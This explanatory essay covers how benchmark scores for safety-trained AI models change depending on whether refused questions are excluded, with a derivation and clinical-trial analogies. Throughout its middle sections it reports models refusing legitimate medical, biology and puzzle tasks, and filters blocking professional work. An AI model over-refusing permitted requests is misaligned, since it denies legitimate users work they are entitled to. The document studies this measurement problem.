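# Measuring what AI safety measures cost in capability when refused questions are left out of the score

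## What a capability cost is, and how questions drop out of a score

A capability cost is how much a safety intervention reduces an AI model's useful performance, on a stated set of tasks and under a stated rule for counting refusals. A safety intervention is anything a developer adds to make a model safer, such as training to decline dangerous requests or a filter on its inputs and outputs. Researchers usually estimate this reduction by giving the model the same test with and without the intervention and taking the difference between the scores.

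The subtraction is simple when both versions answer every question, but the safer version often doesn't. A chatbot with safeguards against bioweapons may decline a virology question that a biology student could see on an exam. Whoever runs the test then has to decide whether to drop the question, mark it wrong, or let another model answer it. That decision alone can make a real loss of capability look like a gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), for example, received very different scores under different rules for refusals.

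### Benchmarks, items and the harness

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a way of marking the answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. For example, AIME24 consists of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave these problems to s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). It solved 12 of them, an accuracy of 40%. They also used GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level questions.

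A program called a harness sends each item to the model, finds the answer in the reply, compares it with the key and keeps the tally. Huang and colleagues used a standard one, the LM Evaluation Harness. Any harness needs a rule for replies that contain no answer. For example, a harness that searches each reply for a letter from A to D won't find one in a polite refusal. Depending on how the programmer wrote the rule, the harness may mark the item wrong, or log an error and leave the item out of the total. The person who publishes the percentage may never have chosen which of these happens.

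### Refusal training, filters and fallback

A refusal occurs when the model itself declines a task. Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model on the pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes most safety training as taking this approach. The dataset can be small; Huang and colleagues made five passes over 1,000 examples. From these examples, the model learns a boundary between requests to answer and requests to decline. No one has written that boundary down, and harmless questions can fall on the wrong side of it.

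A filter is a separate classifier that leaves the model unchanged. It is often a language model trained to recognise harmful text, as with the Llama Guard series. An input filter checks the request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Wang and colleagues also cover filters that check the model's intermediate reasoning. A block occurs when the classifier stops the request or the answer. An output filter may block a good answer that the model has already produced.

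Some services have a fallback model, usually a weaker one, answer the blocked request. This is better for the user than an error message, but it complicates evaluation because the reply can look like any other. Unless the service reports which model wrote the reply, the harness will attribute the result to the wrong model.

### What can happen to one item

A multiple-choice question about how a virus enters a cell can have several outcomes in a service with all of these safeguards. The input filter may block it. If the question gets through, the model may refuse, or it may answer, rightly or wrongly. The output filter may then block the answer. After either block, the service may pass the question to the fallback model, which has its own chance of getting it right.

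So the item can end in five ways: the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or refuses, a filter blocks the exchange, or a fallback model replies instead. Accuracy counts answers only as right or wrong, so someone has to decide how to count the other three outcomes. A refusal is about as useless as a wrong answer to a student who needs the answer tonight, but the two are quite different as evidence about the model. A wrong answer is noisy evidence that the model can't do the item, while a refusal leaves that open. A correct answer from the fallback model is evidence about the fallback model, not the one being tested.

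Real replies also don't always fit neatly into five categories. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared safety-trained models with versions whose refusal mechanism they had removed. Part of the loss of usefulness came from cases where both versions complied but the safety-trained one gave a less useful reply, mainly because it had less usable detail and narrower coverage. A multiple-choice score would miss most of that loss.

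### Where the "alignment tax" came from

The trade-off predates chatbots. Wang and colleagues trace it to image classifiers, where training a network to withstand adversarial noise (small distortions designed to fool it) lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The word "tax" came from people worried about much more powerful AI systems, and at first it had little to do with test scores. The earliest use Wiktionary cites for *alignment tax* is from a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. "Alignment" here means making an AI system try to do what its users or developers want. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", the gap between a system that robustly tries to do what one wants and a system that is as competent as possible. He posted the talk online as *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019),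 where the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax in a comment as "extra technical cost for safety".

Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had expressed a related cost as time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an essay now on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project that cut every corner. One of its analogies was a space probe, which needs far more checking before launch because no one can repair it afterward.

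Researchers began measuring the alignment tax in benchmark points once they had models to test. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared the same models with and without a long prompt of fourteen example conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On Python programming tasks, the prompt made small models worse and the two largest better, so the paper reports the results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used "alignment tax" in a sense closer to its present one. Its InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, scored below the original GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation. Mixing some of the original training objective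 back in reversed much of the drop in scores.

By then the phrase "alignment tax" covered several different costs. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from the winter of 2022–23, separated them into the money and effort of alignment work, the delay before release, and the "performance tax", meaning lower performance than an unaligned baseline on some capability. Only the performance tax is a capability cost as the term is used here. Leike also proposed measuring it in a more commercial unit, the extra computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to get back to the old score. If the model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This unit suits a model that has become slightly less reliable, but it doesn't work for an item that a filter blocks every time, because no amount of extra computing can recover the answer.

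Huang and colleagues coined "safety tax" in 2025 for the loss of reasoning accuracy they saw after refusal training. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 56.3% or 32.5%, depending on the training examples. The measured loss is sometimes negative, so Wang and colleagues overstate it when they write into their definition that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics from rewarding a model for each sound step of its working, which the paper describes as safer than rewarding only the final answer.

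A more careful definition appears in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026). Write $J(\theta_0)$ for the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J(\theta)$ for its performance afterwards. The safety tax is then

$$\text{tax} = \max\{0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\},$$

that is, the size of the drop if there is one and zero otherwise. The formula presupposes that each model has a single performance figure $J$. For a model that declines some of the items, there is no such figure until someone fixes a rule for the refusals.

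Much of this research could overlook the problem because of the benchmarks it used. Yoon and colleagues point out that standard harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms. An algebra contest problem is unlikely to trigger a safeguard, so few answers should be missing, and any drop in the score probably reflects side effects of the training, such as forgetting. To see the mechanisms at work, Yoon and colleagues used questions that sound dangerous but are safe, and had a judge model pick the more helpful of two replies. Their "Safety Cost" is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version without safety training. A refusal still counts in these comparisons, normally as a loss, whereas an accuracy score can leave it out.

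### Who wants the number

Developers want to know a safety method's capability cost because it affects whether anyone adopts the method. *Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes this to pressure to deploy the most capable model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also expects developers to adopt techniques with a low safety tax, which it defines to include both the loss of general capability and the difficulty of implementing the technique. Leike guessed that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch suppliers. These are judgements about incentives more than measurements, but they imply that a developer with a new safeguard would like the figure to be small.

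Buyers want to know what they will get. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and found more users, though Leike concedes that the products also differed in other ways. The problem is clearer for buyers whose legitimate work resembles misuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) discusses people who defend computer networks, whose questions can look like an attacker's. It objects that safety benchmarks count how often a model refuses harmful requests but not how often it refuses legitimate ones, and proposes reporting the rate of wrongful refusals and their effect on the user's work. An accuracy score that omits refused items does not show these buyers the wrongful refusals they care about.

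Regulators have a less direct interest. An authority considering whether to require a filter has reason to ask what lawful users would lose. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites the EU's AI Act and guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, as reasons to produce evaluation evidence that outsiders can interpret. That falls short of a legal demand for a capability-cost figure, but it is relevant to how one should be published, because outsiders will struggle to interpret a percentage without knowing how refusals were handled.

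### One hundred items

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. A benchmark has 100 items. Eighty are ordinary, and 20 are sensitive, meaning they come close enough to a dangerous subject to set off a safeguard. The original model attempts every item and gets 72 of the ordinary ones and 8 of the sensitive ones right. After its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, the model refuses all 20 sensitive items and gets 68 of the ordinary ones right.

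| | Items | Original model, correct | Safer model, correct | Safer model, refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80 | 72 | 68 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 20 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 68 | 20 |

The original model answered all 100 items and got 80 right, so it scores 80% whether or not refusals count as failures. The safer model answered 80 items and got 68 right. Dividing by the 80 items it answered gives the answered-only score, 85%. Dividing by all 100 items gives the refusal-as-failure score, 68%.

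One evaluator can therefore report that safety training raised performance by 5 points, while another using the same log of replies reports that it lowered performance by 12. Under the definition in *SAVeR$^2$*, the first evaluator would record no safety tax and the second a tax of 12 points. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. A reader who saw only the two totals might find 85% plausible, since some safety methods do improve scores. The gain here comes from excluding 20 items that were much harder for the original model than the 80 that stayed.

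The right figure depends on its purpose. A customer who sends only ordinary items can expect about 85% correct answers from the safer model. A customer whose work has the same mix as the benchmark will get 68 correct answers in every 100 requests, so the 85% figure would mislead them. Neither figure can show a researcher whether the training destroyed knowledge, because the model refused 20 questions and might still be able to produce the 8 sensitive answers it used to get right.

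## How leaving out refused questions distorts the comparison

In the 100-item example, the safer model seemed to gain 5 points because the two scores covered different items. Simple algebra gives the size of the error.

### Deriving the distortion

Let $r$ be the share of items that the safer model refuses. Write $p_{0A}$ for the original model's accuracy on the items that the safer model answers, and $p_{0R}$ for the original model's accuracy on the items that the safer model refuses. Write $p_{1A}$ for the safer model's accuracy on the items it answers. The original model attempts everything, so its overall accuracy $p_0$ is a weighted average:

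$$p_0 = (1-r)\,p_{0A} + r\,p_{0R} = p_{0A} + r\,(p_{0R}-p_{0A}).$$

An evaluator who leaves out the refusals subtracts the safer model's answered-only score from this figure. The result, the naive cost, is

$$p_0 - p_{1A} = \underbrace{(p_{0A}-p_{1A})}_{\text{loss on common items}} + \underbrace{r\,(p_{0R}-p_{0A})}_{\text{distortion}}.$$

The loss on common items compares the two models on the same questions. The distortion depends only on the share of questions the safer model refuses and on how much the original model's accuracy on those refused questions differs from its accuracy on the rest.

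In the example, $r$ is 0.20, $p_{0A}$ is 72/80 or 0.90, $p_{0R}$ is 8/20 or 0.40, and $p_{1A}$ is 68/80 or 0.85. So

$$0.80 - 0.85 = (0.90 - 0.85) + 0.20\,(0.40 - 0.90) = 0.05 - 0.10 = -0.05.$$

The training lowered the model's score by 5 points on the questions it still answers. Leaving out the refused questions then shifts the comparison by 10 points in the trained model's favor, so the 5-point loss appears as a 5-point gain.

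The direction of the error depends on which items are left out. The table below repeats the example, changing only how many of the 20 refused items the original model got right.

| Refused items the original model got right | Original model, all items | Safer model, answered only | Naive cost (points) | Loss on common items (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 20 | 80% | 85% | −5 | 5 |
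| 13 of 20 | 85% | 85% | 0 | 5 |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 85% | 5 | 5 |
| 20 of 20 | 92% | 85% | 7 | 5 |

If the refused items are harder than the others, the naive estimate of the capability loss is too low. The loss looks like a gain once $r(p_{0A}-p_{0R})$ exceeds the loss on common items. With a 50-point gap in difficulty, as in the original example, refusing slightly more than 10% of the items is enough to cause this. If the refused items are easier than the others, the estimate is too high.

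The distortion is zero if the safer model refuses nothing, or if the original model did equally well on both groups of items. It can't be larger than $r$, since no two accuracies differ by more than 100 points, so the choice of rule hardly matters for a model that refuses 0.4% of a benchmark.

Models do sometimes refuse easy questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Fable 5 and three other models the 1,273 questions of MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 missed 258 of them, 222 because it refused to answer. All three other models answered 215 of those 258 correctly.

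Anyone who has the original model's item-by-item results and a list of the refusals can calculate the distortion and remove it. The corrected figure still measures only the loss on common items. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) gives a rule for any score that is an average over items. If a share $W$ of the items is left out, the difference between two models on the full set is $(1-W)$ times their difference on the kept items plus $W$ times their difference on the excluded ones. The excluded part can reverse a ranking, and the only way to find out whether it does is to measure it. An evaluator who never sees the refused answers can at most put worst-case bounds on that part.

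### Selecting on a consequence of the safeguard

Statisticians call this error conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which means sorting cases by something the treatment may have changed. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary civics class. A school assigns students to the class at random, and a researcher wants to know whether the class makes them more likely to vote. The researcher compares only students who have little interest in politics after the class ends.

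If the class worked, it raised the interest of students who were open to persuasion and so moved them out of the low-interest group. The students who remain in that group after taking the class are the least likely to vote under any circumstances. Among students who never took the class, the low-interest group still includes the persuadable ones. Comparing the two low-interest groups may therefore make the class seem to reduce voting even though it did not. Montgomery and colleagues show that this bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

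A safeguard changes a benchmark in the same way, by removing the sensitive items from the safer model's average and leaving them in the original model's. Audit experiments are an even closer parallel. In these, researchers measure discrimination by sending requests that differ only in some characteristic of the sender, such as race. They can compare how often people reply, but they can measure the quality of a reply only when there is one. Coppock (2019) explains why this is a problem in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*: "Response is a consequence of treatment."

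Trained researchers often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 and found that 35 conditioned on something the treatment could have affected, and about one in four dropped cases on that basis.

AI evaluators also routinely leave out refusals, though some check what difference it makes. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, excludes refusals and unreadable replies, counts them for each model, and repeats the analysis with each excluded reply replaced by the item's most common answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes similar filtering in tests for social bias. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to judge whether biology requests were safe to accept, and computed the pass rate only over runs that returned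 a valid decision. For GPT-5.5 under one harness, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate requests before the model could decide, so the pass rate on those requests covers at most the other 60%. The paper reports the blocked share separately.

Other benchmarks count refusals as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, does so to keep models from improving their apparent accuracy "by abstaining on difficult items". This prevents that, but the score then mixes a model's knowledge with its tendency to refuse.

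Evaluators can give the same question to both models, whereas the civics researcher can't observe the same student both with and without the class. In the example, dropping the 20 sensitive items from both models' scores gives 90% for the original model and 85% for the safer one, a loss of 5 percentage points on common items. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) includes a check of this kind, limited to questions on which both systems gave a valid answer.

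### When missing answers can be ignored

Whether missing answers distort the comparison depends on why they are missing. Statisticians sort missing data into three categories, which come from Donald Rubin's work. The definitions here follow *Estimating Treatment Effects with Missings Not at Random in the Estimand Framework* (Ruiz de Villa and Badiella, 2025).

Data are *missing completely at random* if every case has the same probability of being missing. A filter that wrongly blocks a random 2% of requests, whatever they contain, would produce refusals of this kind. The answered items are a random sample of the whole benchmark, so leaving out the refusals makes the score a little noisier but doesn't bias it.

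Data are *missing at random* if the probability is the same only within groups that the researcher can observe. The name is unfortunate, because the missingness can follow a strong pattern as long as recorded information accounts for it. Suppose each item carries a label, "ordinary" or "sensitive", and a filter blocks half of the sensitive items without regard to their difficulty. The safer model gets 68 of the 80 ordinary items right, as before, and 3 of the 10 sensitive items that get through. Its answered-only score is 71 out of 90, or about 79%. An evaluator can correct this by giving each group its full weight in the benchmark:

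$$0.80 \times 85\% + 0.20 \times 30\% = 74\%.$$

Compared with the original model's 80%, the measured loss in capability rises from about 1 point to 6. The correction only works if the model answered some items in every group. In the original example, the label explains the refusals perfectly, but the model refused all 20 sensitive items, so there are no answered sensitive items to reweight.

The same difficulty arises in real tests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeats the same task with three different target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from an officially listed agent or a toxin. Reweighting needs labels like these. But refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models, and the models that refused most left few answers in any group.

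Data are *missing not at random* if the probability of being missing still varies for reasons the records don't capture. Output filters make this likely because they block answers based on their content. If a model answers the same question about a toxin twice, once correctly and in detail and once vaguely and wrongly, the filter may well block only the correct answer. Whether an answer is missing then depends on whether it is correct, which is what the evaluator wants to measure, so reweighting by topic would not correct the score.

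Okonkwo and colleagues found signs of filtering at this stage. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist medical questions, Fable 5 refused 305 of the text items. In 266 cases the reply was empty, which suggests the item was blocked before the model wrote anything. The other 39 replies contained substantial clinical reasoning, but the service blocked them.

### What Fable 5.1 refused

Tests by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, clearly show that refusals aren't random. In September 2026 it ran Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on all its biology benchmarks, for a total of 10,552 runs. The model refused all the long tasks and nearly all the tasks on biosecurity and drug development.

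One of the benchmarks was TxBench-PP. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Small-Molecule Preclinical Pharmacology* describes it as 100 tasks in which an agent has to draw conclusions from realistic laboratory data, for example about a compound's potency and safety. Fable 5.1 answered 7 of them. If it had got all 7 right, it would have scored 100% with refusals left out and 7% with refusals counted as failures.

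The refusals followed the subject matter closely:

| Kind of task | What Fable 5.1 did |
| --- | --- |
| Pathogen biology, such as viral escape, antimicrobial resistance and adaptation to a host | Refused almost always |
| Interpreting the human genome, such as disease-related copy numbers or how variants affect drug response | Also drew refusals, though the risk is less clear |
| Writing methods, such as normalization functions or scripts that correct for differences between batches | Refused seldom |
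| Model organisms, such as zebrafish and mice | Never refused |
| Genomic counting without interpretation | Did not refuse |

An average over the answered tasks would therefore measure how well the model writes analysis scripts and studies mice, but very little of its ability in infectious disease. LatchBio didn't try to quantify the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, another Anthropic model. It judged the comparison "quite difficult" because the sample had shrunk and the problems attempted differed in difficulty, so it described individual tasks instead. In one, Fable 5.1 accepted only DNA deletions that at least two tools had found, which avoided inflating the count, while Opus 5 accepted any deletion that any tool reported. This is decent evidence that Fable 5.1 showed better judgement on the tasks that weren't refused, but it can't support a claim about the benchmarks as a whole.

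On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost instantly, which LatchBio took as a sign that an input filter was responsible. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work. In the median run of this kind, the model had written about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) and run four commands before it was blocked. A longer task has more chances to set off a filter, which may be part of why every long task was blocked. If long tasks are also harder, as seems likely, the tasks left in the score are easier than the benchmark as a whole.

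The refusal rate $r$ also depends on the harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, one of the company's other benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time under a harness called Pi and 16.8% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often under Claude Code than under Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Two teams could therefore report different answered-only scores for the same model on the same benchmark only because their harnesses led to different refusals.

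These results came about a month after Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an update that cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%. Anthropic expected users to see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions. The two reports don't contradict each other, because LatchBio tested a newer model on professional research tasks.

Other studies also found that models refuse some kinds of questions more than others. On MedQA, Okonkwo and colleagues found that basic-science questions made up 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused but only 45.1% of those it answered. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had language models judge texts on four tasks. Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of the relevance judgements and none on the other three tasks, probably because the relevance items came from a collection about COVID-19. Refusals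 can also depend on a question's format. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) presented logic puzzles either as stories or in formal notation, and Opus 5 refused all 120 of the formal versions but accepted some of the stories.

### Two models with different gaps

So far, the original model has answered every item. When two models both refuse some items and each is scored only on the items it answered, the comparison can be misleading in a way that can't be detected from their refusal rates. Another invented benchmark has 60 easy items and 40 hard ones. Model X refuses 30 of the easy items, and Model Y refuses 30 of the hard ones.

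| | Easy items, correct / answered | Hard items, correct / answered | Answered-only score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 27 / 30 (90%) | 20 / 40 (50%) | 47 / 70 (67%) |
| Model Y | 51 / 60 (85%) | 4 / 10 (40%) | 55 / 70 (79%) |

Model X is more accurate on both kinds of item but trails by 12 points overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. Both models refused exactly 30% of the benchmark, so comparing their refusal rates would not reveal the problem.

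It can be hard to judge from published totals how much leaving out refused questions distorts a comparison. Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable 5, once they exclude its refusals, meets or exceeds every other model on every benchmark they used. On MedQA, it scored 96.6% on the 1,051 questions it answered, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96.0% on all 1,273.

The study's other figures narrow down how GPT-5 did on the 1,051 questions Fable 5 answered. Fable 5 got 36 of those wrong, so at least 179 of the 215 questions that only Fable 5 missed must have been refusals. GPT-5 therefore got between 179 and 222 of the 222 refused questions right, which puts its accuracy on the 1,051 between 95.1% and 99.2%. Fable 5's 96.6% falls within that range, so the totals don't show which model did better on the questions both answered. A common-items score would show this, and the study collected the item-level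 results needed to compute one.

The comparison gets weaker as refusals increase. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues reran the refused cases with a more neutral prompt, and Fable 5 answered 104 of them. Its top diagnosis was correct in 39.4% of those 104, while the other models scored 20.9% to 27.7% on the full benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues rightly warn that the 104 cases are a self-selected subset and don't show a lead on the benchmark as a whole.

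Eisner had a similar result with Fable 5.1. A content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that produced an answer. Some of those 14 were among the hardest puzzles, so the filter didn't let through only easy ones. But 14 answers are weak evidence for ranking a model against others that answered all 600. Eisner treats the scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds, and objects that a benchmark that counts refusals as failures partly measures what gets past the filter.

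### Losses that a large average hides

Counting every refusal as a failure avoids the distortion in the formula, but an overall average can still hide a loss in one field. If a field makes up a share $w$ of the items and its accuracy drops by $d$ points, the overall average drops by $w \times d$. A 40-point drop in a field that supplies 1% of the items lowers the average by 0.4 points, which most readers would take for noise.

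Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One used the weaker Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the questions that Fable 5 refused, and the other counted those refusals as failures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the overall Vals Index was 75.14% with the substitute answers and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A chemistry department would therefore need to consider the refusals, though a buyer who wanted a general office assistant could reasonably ignore them.

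The loss can be just as uneven within a single field. Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with an additional cybersecurity filter that sent blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. In Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the new version scored about 10 points lower on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. The score fell 2 points on the part that tests integration, from 61.33% to 59.33%, and 19.3 points on the part that tests debugging from the records of running systems, from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on Mercor's benchmark of professional-services work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

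An average across languages can also mislead. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training reduced capability more in some languages than in others. On questions near the safety boundary, these differences closely followed the rate of mistaken refusals.

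## What clinical trials learned about excluding participants

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Some patients in a trial stop taking their pills, switch treatments, move away or die, and researchers must decide whether to include them in the analysis.

### Who stays in the analysis

In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get the new treatment and which get the alternative, often a placebo (a dummy treatment). On average, this makes the two groups alike in age, severity of illness, diligence and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups therefore comes from the treatment or from luck. This holds only for the groups that chance formed. If researchers later remove people for something the treatment may have influenced, they make the same mistake as the researcher in the civics example.

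*Intention-to-treat* analysis keeps all participants in the group they started in, regardless of what they did afterwards. *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, Curt Furberg's article in the James Lind Library, traces the idea to 1941. In a trial of a whooping cough vaccine, Joseph Bell noted that children could go without the vaccine or get another one elsewhere. He knew of no way to group the children by the vaccinations they actually received "without destroying the randomness of the selection", so he compared the original groups.

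*Per-protocol* analysis keeps only the participants who followed the plan. It is appealing because people who never take a drug can't benefit from it, and patients want to know what will happen if they do take it. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* explains, for people who combine trial results, how the two methods count excluded participants. Intention-to-treat adds each one to the denominator of their original group, and to the numerator if they had the event the trial counts. Per-protocol leaves them out of both, just as an answered-only score leaves out refused questions.

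*Modified intention-to-treat* falls between the two and has no agreed definition. Researchers usually keep most participants but drop some, such as those who never took a dose. *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials* (Abraha, Cherubini and colleagues, 2015) found 118 trials that departed from intention-to-treat in ways like this, only seven of which used the word "modified". The departure involved the treatment a participant received in 75% of the trials and missing measurements after the start in 47%.

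*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guidance document for trial protocols, warns that excluding participants who did not follow the treatment plan is most likely to cause bias when the groups differ in how often or why participants departed from it. In a test of a safety intervention, the frequency of refusals or the reasons for them almost always differ between groups, because the intervention produces the refusals.

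### Three trials

The Coronary Drug Project tested several drugs in people who had survived a heart attack. In the group assigned to clofibrate, a cholesterol drug, patients who took at least 80% of their pills died much less often than patients who took fewer. Anyone who looked only at that group might have concluded that clofibrate saved lives when people actually took it. In 1980 the researchers published the same comparison for the placebo group. Furberg gives these figures alongside those from a later trial of aspirin:

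| Group | Deaths, all patients | Deaths, good adherence | Deaths, poor adherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clofibrate | 18.2% | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo (clofibrate trial) | 19.4% | 15.1% | 28.2% |
| Aspirin | 10.9% | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Placebo (aspirin trial) | 9.7% | 5.1% | 22.0% |

Dummy pills can't plausibly explain a 13-point gap in mortality, so people who take their pills faithfully must differ from people who don't. Perhaps they are healthier to begin with or look after themselves better. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the Coronary Drug Project barely changed the gap. Decades later, a reanalysis that also adjusted for predictors of adherence recorded during the trial reduced it to somewhere between −0.7 and 4.5 points, with wide margins of error. Researchers can therefore sometimes correct for this kind of selection, but only with good records of why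 people stopped. The questions a model doesn't refuse may likewise be the ones it would have done well on anyway.

The Joint Study of Extracranial Arterial Occlusion excluded patients who had been harmed by the treatment it was testing. The trial randomly assigned people with narrowed arteries on both sides of the neck to surgery or medical treatment. Its 1970 report left out 5 surgical patients who died and 10 who had permanent deficits after the operation, and followed the remaining 79. Among the patients available for follow-up, surgery appeared to cut the risk of further strokes, temporary attacks or death by 26% (P = 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the treatments were equally good). When David Sackett and Michael Gent included all the patients in a 1979 analysis, the reduction fell to 17% (P = 0.09).

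In the Anturane Reinfarction Trial, more than 1,500 heart attack survivors received either a placebo or Anturane, a gout drug that also affects blood platelets. The published analysis included 62 cardiac deaths on placebo and 43 on Anturane (P = 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). It left out nine patients, eight of them on Anturane, whom the organisers declared ineligible or non-compliant after they had died. Three had not taken their medicine, and the organisers removed the other six for reasons such as another illness or late entry into the trial. Including all nine raises the counts to 63 and 51, and P to above 0.2. Robert Temple, who had reviewed the trial at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), goes through these figures in a slide presentation, *Data Quality* (Temple, 2018), and calls the removals "to be blunt, ridiculous".

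Temple also disputed how the trial had classified causes of death. The trial had reported 24 sudden deaths on placebo and 6 on Anturane in the first six months, but the counts were 18 and 11 by the time Temple had checked about half of all the deaths. This check was also flawed, since Temple did it alone and knew which treatment each patient had received. An advisory committee had recommended approving the drug for preventing sudden death in those first months, but the FDA turned it down in April 1980. Supporters of the trial thought that analysing everyone would dilute the effect of a drug on eligible patients who took it properly. That concern is reasonable in general, but it doesn't justify deciding who was eligible after seeing who had died. An evaluator who classifies replies as refusals after seeing the scores is similarly free to choose exclusions that favour a particular result.

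### The size of the bias across many trials

Exclusions can change a trial's result, but the famous cases are famous partly because the change was large. To find the typical effect, Tierney and Stewart (2004), in *Investigating patient exclusion bias in meta-analysis*, examined 133 cancer trials with 21,905 patients. They had individual patient records, so they could analyse each trial both with everyone and with only the patients its investigators had kept. In 92 of the trials, investigators had excluded between 0.3% and 38% of patients. The exclusions did not clearly favour either side in individual trials, but when Tierney and Stewart pooled trials of the same question (a meta-analysis), the results based on the kept patients tended to be better for the new treatment (P = 0.03).

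Of the designs, this one best isolates the effect of exclusions, because it varies them within the same trial. The effects were mostly modest, but they may be larger in other trials, since investigators willing to share their records for a joint analysis are probably more careful than average.

In *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials*, Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues (2009) compared 167 trials of treatments for arthritis of the hip or knee. Of these, 128 had excluded some patients or left it unclear whether they had. On average, those trials reported reductions in pain that were 0.13 standard deviations larger than in the other 39. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.29 larger to 0.04 smaller, so the average difference could be zero. But 0.13 is a quarter to a half of the typical benefit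 of an arthritis treatment. Across the 14 meta-analyses that supplied the trials, the difference ranged from 0.82 in one direction to 0.35 in the other. When Nüesch and colleagues kept only the trials without exclusions, the results of six meta-analyses were no longer statistically significant, partly because far fewer patients were left.

Abraha and colleagues compared 310 trials from many fields of medicine by how they described their analysis: 84 reported standard intention-to-treat, 118 reported some deviation from it, and 108 mentioned neither. An odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome. The trials with deviations had odds ratios 0.83 times those of the standard trials (95% interval 0.71 to 0.96). If standard trials of a drug gave an odds ratio of 0.80, trials with deviations would on average give about 0.66. Adjusting for sample size, funding and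 other features lowered the ratio between the two groups from 0.83 to 0.80.

The exclusions may not have caused this difference. Nearly half of the trials that reported standard intention-to-treat had also excluded participants, and the gap remained after Abraha and colleagues adjusted for whether exclusions had occurred. The results of trials with deviations also looked no more favorable than those of the 108 trials that mentioned no approach. A "modified" analysis may partly be a sign of other flexible choices the study couldn't observe.

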